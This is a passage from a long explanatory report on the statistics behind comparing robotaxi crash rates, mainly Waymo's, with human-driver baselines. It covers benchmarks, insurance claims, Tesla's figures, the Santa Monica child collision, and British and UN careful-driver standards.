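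Jang filtered out minor contacts in several ways. Some versions required an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, and others used a reasonable-person test like IIHS's. Under every version, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, while for human drivers the two were equally common.

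Other differences depended on which crashes were counted. Reversing crashes seemed to be ten times as common among driverless cars when Jang counted any crash that ended with a tow, but no reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only those in which the *other* vehicle was towed. Robotaxi companies tow a car that can no longer drive itself, even if the only damage is a misaligned sensor, so a tow indicates less damage for a robotaxi than for a private car.

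The shares cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than people. Suppose people have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them single-vehicle. Over the same distance, one fleet has 40 crashes, 4 of them single-vehicle, and another has 200, 20 of them single-vehicle. Single-vehicle crashes are 10% of the total for both fleets, half the human share. But the first fleet has a fifth as many single-vehicle crashes as people do, while the second has the same number as people and twice as many crashes overall. A fleet's share of single-vehicle crashes would also fall if other drivers began hitting its cars from behind more often, even if it had as many single-vehicle crashes as before.

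Jang's checks are also relevant to IIHS's method, since both rely on companies' written accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model, which was given only the account, reached the same result in 7 of them. It also classified 18% of airbag crashes as not reportable because the account never mentioned the airbag. IIHS avoided that mistake by checking each report's separate airbag entry. On a set of incidents chosen to match IIHS's, Jang's model classified 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for IIHS.

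### Empty cars

A car with a human driver always has at least one occupant who could be injured, but a robotaxi often drives empty between passengers. In IIHS's data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Only 6 of those had an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers. Jang found that people were injured in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

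Empty cars can't explain all of Waymo's advantage. If its empty cars had crashed with the same consequences as its occupied ones, IIHS would have counted about 29 crashes with an injury or unknown outcome instead of 21. That would be 0.58 per million miles, about a third of the human rate for the same outcomes. Waymo adds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injuries.

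Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the question. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver should ignore the safety of empty cars. For a city, an empty car does put fewer people at risk, but Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse the benefit. Waymo replies that it would have to increase total traffic by more than 80% to cause more crashes overall. Its own rates do not support that figure. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77, the fleet would increase total injury crashes if less than about 18% of its miles replaced human driving of average risk, even if it added very little to total traffic. The share of miles that replace human driving is unknown, as was the share of replaced use in the invented example of the new system whose users tripled their use.

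### Fatal crashes

IIHS found no fatal crashes among the automated vehicles in its study. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 22 per billion. A fleet with that rate would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have none about a third of the time, so Waymo's lack of fatal crashes through the end of 2024 is very weak evidence that its rate is lower. A fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below the human rate.

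A single death is weak evidence that a driving system is dangerous. Kusano and colleagues imagine a driver who has a fatal crash after 10 million miles, a rate of 100 per billion miles. That is more than four times the national benchmark of 22.3 for surface streets, but the 95% interval runs from 3 to 557, which includes the benchmark. They expect a firm comparison to take hundreds of millions or billions of miles, depending on how much the driver's rate differs from the benchmark. More human data would hardly help. Waymo calculates that, for airbag crashes, the uncertainty barely shrinks once the benchmark covers 100 million human miles, because nearly all of it comes from the fleet's small number of crashes.

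Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them only together with serious injuries. At the national rate, its 271.3 million miles would lead to about six fatal crashes, and only a count of zero or one would be significantly lower. A fleet that had halved the risk would have a count that low about 20% of the time, and one that had cut it by 80% would do so about two-thirds of the time. The combined figure is more encouraging. Waymo had about 3 crashes that caused death or serious injury, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. But serious injuries are far more common than deaths, so a fleet could do very well on the combined measure without reducing fatal crashes by nearly as much.

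## Crash statistics: which drivers, roads and cars form the comparison

Even after researchers agree on which crashes to count, they have to decide whose driving to compare with a robotaxi fleet's. Human crash rates vary with the city, the street, the hour, the driver and the age of the car. The table compares three real human crash rates for 2022 with the rate of a hypothetical San Francisco robotaxi fleet that has 5 police-reported crashes per million miles.

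| Human baseline | Human rate per million miles | Invented fleet compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all roads | 3.3 | 52% higher |
| San Francisco, surface streets | 5.86 | 15% lower |
| San Francisco, surface streets, weighted by where Waymo drives | 8.08 | 38% lower |

The national rate comes from Waymo's safety page. It is low partly because it includes freeways and rural roads, where people drive long distances with few crashes. The San Francisco rates come from *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), a study by Waymo employees.

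### Matching the places and hours

Chen and colleagues wanted to know how often people would crash if they drove in the same places as Waymo's cars. They divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and used police records and traffic estimates to calculate a human crash rate for each cell. They then averaged those rates, giving more weight to the cells where Waymo drove more:

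reweighted benchmark = Σₛ mₛλₛ / Σₛ mₛ

Here mₛ is the number of miles Waymo drove in cell s, and λₛ is the human crash rate there. Suppose people crash 10 times per million miles downtown and 3 times in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 4.4 crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the human benchmark weighted to match is 7.9.

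The next table shows how much the method changed the human crash rates, based on 21.9 million Waymo miles up to June 2024. A value of 1.38 means the reweighted rate is 38% above the county average.

| Outcome | San Francisco | Phoenix area | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
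| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

The figures for deaths are too uncertain to show a change in either direction. For the other outcomes, the county average mostly understates how often people crash on the streets that Waymo uses. IIHS, which did not reweight its benchmark within each urban area, found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was 35% below the human rate. If reweighting raised that benchmark by 38% too, Waymo's rate would be 53% below it.

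Reweighting doesn't always favour Waymo. Its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district where people crash less often than in the rest of the city. The multiplier was then below 1, so a comparison with the county average would have overstated Waymo's safety relative to human drivers. The multiplier rose as Waymo expanded into the busier northeast. In Arizona, it was 1.01 for an early fleet that drove only in the suburb of Chandler and 1.14 for the later fleet, which also served downtown Phoenix. A company that compares its record with that of human drivers over several years therefore needs a different human benchmark for each period.

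Time of day also affects the comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., while human drivers drove 24.1% of theirs. Human drivers' rate of airbag crashes in those hours was 52% above their daily average. Weighting by time of day alone raised the human benchmark by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for airbag crashes. This adjustment is rougher, because it relies on 2016 traffic data that covers all types of road and vehicle. Chen and colleagues also had no data to adjust for place and time together.

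Some of the extra crashes at night are probably due to drunk or tired drivers rather than difficult conditions. The reweighted benchmark works for estimating how many crashes a city would avoid if robotaxis replaced the people who now drive at those hours. But it overstates how hard those miles would be for a sober, rested driver. It may also be the wrong baseline for an individual passenger, since someone who takes a robotaxi home from a bar might otherwise have taken an Uber.

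### Two comparisons with ride-hail drivers

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, wanted a benchmark based on ride-hail drivers, so it worked with the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which studied people driving leased cars for ride-hail services in San Francisco. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that national crash data can't produce a suitable crash rate for this kind of driving, and that the researchers limited the study to the area where Cruise first planned to operate.

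Researchers estimated that ride-hail drivers crashed once every 15,414 miles, or 64.9 times per million miles. This is the very high human rate from the recording studies discussed earlier. Cruise announced that in its first million driverless miles it had 65% fewer collisions than ride-hail drivers, and 74% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. According to Cruise's *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark*, those percentages were based on a coarser estimate of the ride-hail crash rate than the final one.

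Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, criticise the benchmark for two choices that could make the human crash rate too high. The researchers who built the benchmark combined two data sets that partly covered the same cars, so they may have counted some crashes twice. They also had a rate they considered reliable for a small part of the city, but used a higher one for the whole city.

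Chen and Shladover made their own comparison within San Francisco, using the crashes and mileage that Uber reported to the state for 2020. They found that:

- automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often per mile as Uber drivers;
- driverless Waymo cars crashed less often than Uber drivers;
- driverless Cruise cars crashed more often than Uber drivers.

They add that there was too little data to conclude that any of these systems was safer or less safe than people. Still, whether Cruise did better or worse than human drivers depended on which group of ride-hail drivers it was compared with. Waymo did better in both comparisons, since its rate was also 70% below that of the recorded ride-hail drivers.

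The likely reason is how crashes got into each human record. Sensors in the leased cars could detect slight bumps that nobody would report. Uber's records have complaint numbers and filing dates, which suggests that many crashes appeared in them only because someone complained. Robotaxi companies had to report nearly any contact, so the Uber comparison was probably unfair to them.

Uber's record has other weaknesses as a baseline. Chen and Shladover counted all of its crashes in San Francisco, but only the miles from trips that both started and ended there. A crash on a trip to the airport could be counted without the trip's miles, making Uber drivers look worse. The Uber data also came from 2020, when the pandemic made traffic unusual, while the driverless data came from 2022 and 2023. Chen and Shladover had little choice, because Lyft's data for 2020 was only 30% complete and both companies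 withheld much of their data for 2021.

None of these rates would have shown what went wrong in Cruise's best-known crash. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then dragged her 20 feet to the kerb, whereas a human driver would probably have stopped, as Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts. In a crash rate, this counts as one crash started by a person. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

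### Cummings's less favourable results

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, has reached less favourable conclusions about robotaxis. According to Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, she studied Cruise, Waymo and Zoox in California and found a relatively high number of crashes. She attributed them to "phantom braking" (braking for no good reason) and to the cars' inability to deal with how people drive.

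She also wrote the preprint discussed earlier, which put Waymo's crash rate at about four times the human rate. The table keeps Waymo's rate at the 16.5 contacts per million miles that Kusano and colleagues used to reproduce her result, and changes the human rate one step at a time:

| Human rate | Per million miles | Waymo's rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| National, police-reported | 4.1 | 4.0 |
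| San Francisco, police-reported | 5.86 | 2.8 |
| The same, weighted by where Waymo drives | 8.08 | 2.0 |
| San Francisco, including estimated unreported crashes | 10.5 | 1.6 |
| The same, weighted by where Waymo drives | 14.5 | 1.1 |

The last row assumes that reweighting raises the rate of unreported crashes by the same 38%. All the local figures are approximate, partly because the weights include miles that Waymo drove after the period Cummings studied. Matching the location halves the ratio but doesn't reverse the result. The rest of the gap comes mostly from differences in which crashes are counted.

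*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), a guide to studies of this kind, also notes that Cummings combined driverless cars with cars that had a person behind the wheel, and that an insurance study that favoured Waymo did the same.

These objections concern the overall rate, so Cummings could still be right about phantom braking. A car that brakes unpredictably may cause crashes in which the driver behind is legally at fault. For Waymo, IIHS's data offers some evidence against a large effect. Its cars were rear-ended somewhat less often than human-driven cars, though the difference could be due to chance.

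### Insurance claims and newer cars

Luigi Di Lillo of the reinsurance company Swiss Re and his colleagues, some of them at Waymo, used insurance claims instead of crash reports. They looked at third-party liability claims, in which someone demands payment from another driver's insurer for damage or injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that they found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles.

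| Human baseline | Reduction in property-damage claims | Reduction in injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of the latest cars | 86% | 90% |

Based on these percentages, average drivers would have had about 75 property-damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%, even if the human rate is exactly right.

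Insurance claims differ from police reports because they partly measure responsibility. If someone runs into the back of a stopped robotaxi, the police may record a crash for both vehicles, but there will normally be no claim against the robotaxi. A scrape that nobody reports to the police can still lead to a claim. Claims are much rarer than the contacts that companies report to NHTSA. Jang counts 648 Waymo crashes in about 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million, while the insurance study found about 0.43 claims per million miles.

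Counting insurance claims avoids having to decide which scrapes a reasonable person would report, because a claim is filed only when someone wants compensation. But the count could miss crashes caused by phantom braking, because insurers usually hold the driver behind responsible. A low claim rate is good evidence that a fleet rarely causes damage it has to pay for, but weaker evidence about how often people are hurt in crashes with its cars.

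The human side of the comparison also has problems. Swiss Re knew where policyholders lived but not where they drove, so the researchers weighted the human claim rates by how much Waymo drove in each postcode. A suburban commuter's downtown crash therefore counts towards the suburban rate. Chen and Shladover point out that the first version of the study also relied on estimates of how far people drove each year. That version didn't separate freeways from other roads. People usually crash less per mile on freeways, so including freeway driving probably made the human rate too low for a comparison with Waymo's mostly surface-street driving and understated Waymo's advantage.

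The comparison with newer cars is useful because many of them can brake automatically or warn a driver who drifts out of a lane. The percentages imply that their drivers had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. The technology may not account for all of that difference, since people who buy new cars may also drive differently. The stricter baseline barely changes the result for Waymo because its claim rate is so low. But a fleet with 15% fewer injury claims than drivers in general would be safer than they are and less safe than drivers of newer cars.

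Jang asks how an insurer should set a price when a robotaxi company enters a new city. The insurer can combine the city's own record with the average for other cities, relying more on the local record as data accumulates. In Jang's model, the weight on a city's own record was only 0.12 to 0.46, even in the four cities where Waymo had driven most. The safety record in Phoenix is limited evidence about Miami, which has different roads and pedestrians. Each software update can also change how the robotaxis drive, so a record built up over several years averages in the performance of software the company no longer uses.

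### Tesla's figures and the driver behind the wheel

For years, Tesla has published how many miles its customers drive per crash with its driver-assistance software on, alongside figures for its cars without the software and for the United States as a whole. The software steers and brakes, but a person has to supervise it. Several differences between the groups could make the software look safer than it is.

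Differences in road type can make Tesla's driving software look safer than it is. Suppose Tesla owners crash once per million miles on freeways and four times per million miles on other roads, whether or not the software is on. If 90% of the miles with the software on are on freeways, compared with 40% of the miles with it off, the overall crash rates are 1.3 and 2.8 per million miles. The software would appear to prevent 54% of crashes, even though it has no effect in this example.

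In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles Under Sparse Data*, transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's crash rates for road type and driver age. Before adjustment, Teslas using Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, had a 43% lower crash rate than Teslas using only simpler safety features. Adjusting for freeway driving reduced the difference to 10%. Adjusting for the age of Tesla's drivers would raise the company's reported crash rates by another 11%. Goodall could not compare Tesla directly with the general public because the company had not made clear how serious a crash had to be to count.

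Comparing Waymo's freeway driving with a human benchmark from surface streets would also mix different types of road. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, therefore gives human crash rates for both freeways and surface streets in several cities.

The age of the car matters too, since the national average includes many old vehicles. The insurance study suggests that age could account for a difference of perhaps 14% to 20% in claims, even without self-driving software. Teslas driven with the software off are a better baseline in this respect, but owners still choose when to turn it on. They may drive manually in heavy rain or confusing roadworks and leave the easier miles to the software.

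Miles per crash can also mislead readers. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues compare two imaginary systems. One travels 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and the other travels 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles further between crashes than their benchmarks, but the first prevents 25% of crashes and the second prevents 50%. They recommend reporting crashes per mile, which makes the comparison easier to read.

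Most importantly, a person still supervises Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, so even a perfectly adjusted comparison would show only that a person with the software is safer than a person without it. The insurer Lemonade examined Tesla's data and decided that the software justified cutting its rates by 50%, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human*. Lemonade loses money if it is wrong, so its decision is some evidence that supervised driving with the software leads to fewer or cheaper claims. It is not evidence that the software could drive safely alone, because the supervising driver may have prevented many crashes.

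Research that combines self-driving and driver-assistance systems has the same limitation. Abdel-Aty and Ding compared 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers and found that the automated vehicles had lower odds of an accident in most situations. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that their data included both kinds of system.

Federal crash reports omit mileage, which also makes it harder to judge Tesla's driverless robotaxis. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo wrote in December 2025 that only Waymo had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. Waymo's favourable results are therefore weak evidence of how its competitors would compare with human drivers.

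### What the RAVE checklist requires

The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) proposes common standards for these studies. It grew out of a meeting in Washington in January 2024. Its fifteen authors came from universities, insurers, IIHS and companies including Waymo and Cruise. They made fifteen broad recommendations and divided each into specific items marked "required" or "recommended". Even the required items apply only where they are relevant and the data allows.

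| What researchers should do | Status |
|---|---|
| Address differences in how crashes are reported | Required |
| Use the same units for both groups | Required |
| State the driving locations, such as road type and area | Required |
| State whether a person was operating or supervising the car | Required |
| Discuss possible biases from the data and the analysis | Required |
| Address differences in exposure, such as time of day or driver age | Recommended |
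| Show in a table how the two groups differ | Recommended |
| Test whether other methods would change the result | Recommended |
| Name the driving system | Recommended |

Researchers who follow only the required items must disclose that they compared robotaxis in San Francisco with people driving on surface streets there. They don't have to adjust for the age of drivers or cars, or for the neighbourhoods or hours in which each group drove, although the choice of neighbourhoods alone moved the human benchmark by 38%. They should still mention these as possible biases, but a reader may not learn how large the biases are. One reason for this leniency is that the data, such as traffic by place and hour, often doesn't exist.

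When a bias remains, the checklist advises researchers to choose methods that underestimate the safety of the automated system. To do that, they need to know something about the bias. Using the county average would underestimate the safety of Waymo's later driving in San Francisco, but it would have exaggerated the company's safety when its cars drove mostly in the Sunset.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues also want companies and researchers to publish their benchmarks before a fleet has driven many miles, stating which crashes they will count, which data they will use, how they will adjust for differences in driving, and when they expect to have enough data. This would make it harder to try many comparisons and publish only the flattering ones. A company can't know in advance exactly where its cars will drive, so it can commit only to a formula for calculating the human crash rate, not to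 a fixed rate.

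## The attentive driver and the careful driver as standards

Observed crash rates include crashes by drunk and distracted drivers, so an assessor who wants a stricter baseline can use a hypothetical driver instead. Waymo has built a computer model of a driver who always pays attention, and lawmakers have written descriptions of a careful driver.

### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo's NIEON model ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict") represents a driver who is sober, awake and always looking at the danger. A conflict here is a situation that will end in a collision unless someone brakes or swerves hard. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) acknowledges that such a consistent driver "simply does not exist in the human population".

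The model first has to determine when the driver reacts. In a laboratory, researchers can time how long people take to respond to a brake light. In real traffic there is often no clear signal to "start the clock", as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) puts it. Waymo starts the clock at the first surprising evidence. For each type of scenario, its analysts write down what a driver would expect, such as the car ahead continuing at the same speed, and the surprising alternative, such as the car braking hard. They then mark when the evidence for the alternative begins (T₁) and when it is complete (T₂). The response time is a straight-line function of the gap:

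response time = a + b × (T₂ − T₁)

Waymo estimates a and b from recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. If, for illustration, a is 0.5 seconds and b is 0.8, a driver takes 0.66 seconds to respond to a sudden event lasting 0.2 seconds (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2), and 2.1 seconds to respond to a gradual one lasting 2 seconds (0.5 + 0.8 × 2).

Once the driver reacts, braking builds up over about 0.28 seconds to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², a value taken from human crashes and near-crashes. The model also tries swerving left and right while braking, unless that would take the car off the road.

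According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo uses NIEON as a pass mark for its software in simulated conflicts. It can make the test stricter by lowering the parameter *a*, which is roughly like choosing a quicker percentile of human drivers. Waymo therefore sets the standard its own product has to meet.

### Results in reconstructed fatal crashes

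In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the model with Waymo's software using fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed 91 of the 107 crashes. The Waymo researchers kept the 72 that involved suitable vehicles and roads, and replaced one driver at a time with their software.

In 52 simulations the software replaced the driver who made the first surprising move, and it avoided every crash by not making that move. In the other 39 it replaced the driver who had to respond. Three of those crashes were unavoidable because another vehicle hit the car from behind. The software avoided 20 others through ordinary caution, such as slowing early for a car edging into an intersection. The remaining 16 conflicts needed urgent action.

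| Driver in the 16 conflicts | Collisions avoided | Reduction in serious injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original human drivers | 0 | (baseline) |
| NIEON model | 10 | 84% |
| Waymo's software | 12 | 93% |

The original drivers avoided none of the crashes because the researchers selected only fatal ones, so beating them proves little. Waymo's lead over the attentive model is more informative, but it comes from two collisions. The software also had a lower injury risk in each of the six collisions that the model failed to avoid, mainly because it responded sooner. In three of them, the model had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

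Studying crashes caused by people also can't uncover mistakes that only driverless cars make. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos from August 2025 to March 2026. In the crashes where the Waymo may have been at fault, it had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long. One stopped in a freeway lane just past an entrance ramp, and two other vehicles collided as one of them tried to get around it.

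Scanlon and colleagues had NIEON, the attentive-driver model, take over Waymo's car at the speed it was already going, to isolate the emergency response. In one crash, the original driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while Waymo's software drove at the limit. Starting at that higher speed, NIEON reacted too late, and the injury risk was slightly higher than in the original fatal crash. The researchers say their results cover only what a driver does after a conflict has emerged, and that judging earlier caution would need another model.

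### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles.

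The car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph in a school zone. The limit there was 25 mph, but about 40 feet before the crash site the car had left a stretch where the limit was 15 mph. The weather was clear and the road was dry. Five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went around its front and ran across the road behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. A Waymo employee in Michigan called 911.

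Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* says that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. In the company's model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo called the difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver". If the figures are right, the benefit was large, since an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

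Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objected to the comparison itself. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argued that the right baseline is a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks. He also argued that a child running out between cars at school drop-off is an ordinary event. A careful driver would have slowed down before the girl appeared or, as he told Axios, taken a different route.

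Waymo starts the counterfactual when the child becomes visible and assumes the human driver is also going 17 mph. Koopman starts it earlier, when the driver can see that the street is full of children and parents, because he also wants to judge the driver's speed. The stepwise baseline for side-effect penalties had the same limitation as Waymo's, since it treated a door the agent had just opened as part of the starting conditions.

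To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose the human takes half a second to start braking and then brakes as NIEON does. Waymo's 14 mph figure then implies how far ahead the child was when she appeared, and that distance can be used to test the same driver at other speeds.

| Human driver's speed when the child appears | Reason for that speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | The speed limit | About 25 mph |
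| 17 mph | The speed of Waymo's car | 14 mph |
| 12 mph | Extra caution at drop-off time | No impact |

Longer response times lead to the same three results. Waymo's car, which hit the girl at under 6 mph, did much better than the first two drivers and worse than the third. At 15 mph, the speed limit on the stretch of road it had just left, the car could probably have avoided her, because braking equally hard from the same point would have stopped it in time. These estimates assume the girl would have appeared at the same distance, but a slower car would have reached the spot later, when she might already have crossed.

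Koopman has not shown that careful drivers go 12 mph on that street, and many people probably drive faster than the Waymo did. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers. It is also not publicly known whether the car had already slowed down because of the school. But Waymo's own research supports Koopman's view that early caution matters. In the Chandler simulations, early caution prevented 20 of the 36 avoidable crashes in which the software had to respond to someone else, while emergency manoeuvres prevented 12.

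### The federal investigations

NHTSA opened an investigation on January 28. According to its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby, how the software is meant to behave around schools, and what the car did after the impact. These questions are much closer to Koopman's baseline than to Waymo's. The document says the child ran out from behind one of several double-parked vehicles, whereas the NTSB later described a queue at a stop sign. Investigators will have to settle such details before they can say what a careful driver would have noticed.

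The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its findings in March, and neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion since. In November, NHTSA opened a separate query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The baseline is disputed here too. Waymo has said its vehicles are safer around school buses than human drivers are, while Koopman says the available data suggests they are perhaps ten times worse.

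### Careful and competent drivers in law

British law already judges human drivers by whether they are "careful and competent". The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the same standard to driverless vehicles. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

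A fleet might reduce deaths without matching a careful driver, if its cars drove only slightly better than average. It might also match a careful driver and still increase deaths, if it drew enough passengers away from trains.

The Department for Transport published draft principles in *Automated Vehicles* (June 2026). The draft sets the standard at the lowest level the Act allows, equivalence with careful and competent drivers. The department treats these drivers as better than average, and argues that nobody has defined a higher standard and that imposing one would delay the benefits.

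The ten draft principles describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, predicting hazards and adapting to the weather. The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, because early fleets will be too small to produce significant results and crash data arrives only after the government has decided whether to authorise a vehicle. The department assumes that vehicles which behave carefully in tests will be as safe as careful drivers overall. This could be wrong if they fail in rare situations that the tests leave out, which makes the yearly monitoring that the Act also requires especially important.

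The draft says that human data a developer uses in a comparison should come from similar places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A favourable comparison with the average driver in Phoenix would therefore not be enough. The department also suggests that Waymo's ideal driver, NIEON, "may resemble" a careful and competent one under some definitions. The resemblance is partial, because the draft requires vehicles to anticipate hazards and NIEON doesn't model anticipation.

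For automated lane-keeping systems, Dutch regulators are considering defining the standard more concretely as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British consultation closed on September 9, and the final principles should go before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association.

The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 and UN Regulation 157 also compare automated vehicles with human drivers. Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on highways, bases its requirements on a modelled driver with a fixed response time. A fixed time is easy to apply, but Scanlon and colleagues object that real response times depend on the situation. People respond quickly to sudden dangers and slowly to gradual ones, so a single figure will tend to make the standard too lenient in the first case and too strict in the second.

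On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, which should come into force in early 2027, requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver" and no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft set no single performance figure. Manufacturers instead have to make a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, so two manufacturers could satisfy the rule with different ideas of what a careful driver does. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning rather than a validation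 of the technology.

### How safe is safe enough?

The main argument for an average-driver standard is that it saves lives sooner. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of US state highway safety offices, argues in its *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that "progress, not perfection" should be the standard, as it was for seat belts and airbags. People drive badly now and will keep doing so while regulators wait for something better. Scanlon and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Kalra and Groves, which found that deploying a slightly better-than-human system early would benefit society more than waiting for a much better one.

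Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and driverless cars could replace all of those drivers at once. A system that is 10% safer would save 4,000 lives a year. If a system that is 50% safer is ten years away, waiting for it would mean 40,000 deaths that the first system would have prevented. The first system would probably also improve with use, which strengthens the case for deploying it early.

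The calculation changes if early deployment causes a backlash. If regulators responded to a few terrible crashes by keeping all driverless cars off the road after the better system was ready, each year of delay would lead to 20,000 more deaths, and two years would cancel the whole gain. Koopman considers this a real danger and says that the first death for which Waymo is clearly at fault could threaten the company and perhaps the industry. Setting a standard above careful human driving could also significantly increase public support, according to a DG Cities survey cited by the Department for Transport.

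The other main argument for a higher standard is that a few very dangerous drivers raise the average. Suppose sober drivers crash once per million miles, while impaired drivers crash ten times per million miles and account for 5% of all driving. The average is then 1.45 crashes per million miles. A driverless car that is 20% safer than average crashes 1.16 times per million miles, which is 16% more often than a sober driver. Crashes would fall by 20% if the car replaced all drivers, but they would rise if only sober drivers switched to it.

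Defenders of the average-driver baseline can reply that if a city bans robotaxis, its actual drivers will do the driving, including the drunk ones, rather than a set of careful drivers. Even removing one bad habit may achieve less than expected. Scanlon and colleagues describe research in which drivers who weren't using a phone were more likely to do something else distracting. The reply is strong for judging whether a fleet reduces deaths overall, but weaker for a sober person deciding whether to ride in one of its cars, or for a pedestrian hit by a car that a careful driver would have stopped.

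Some critics reject human driving as a baseline altogether, because road deaths are already too high. Several respondents to the Department for Transport's call for evidence, summarised in *Automated vehicles* (2026), said the public expects far more of driverless vehicles than of people, and pointed to the stricter standards for rail and aviation. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites an estimate that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of public transit riders. A city deciding how to spend its transport budget should take that comparison seriously, but it is less relevant to a trip at 2 a.m. on a route with no bus, where the alternative is another car.

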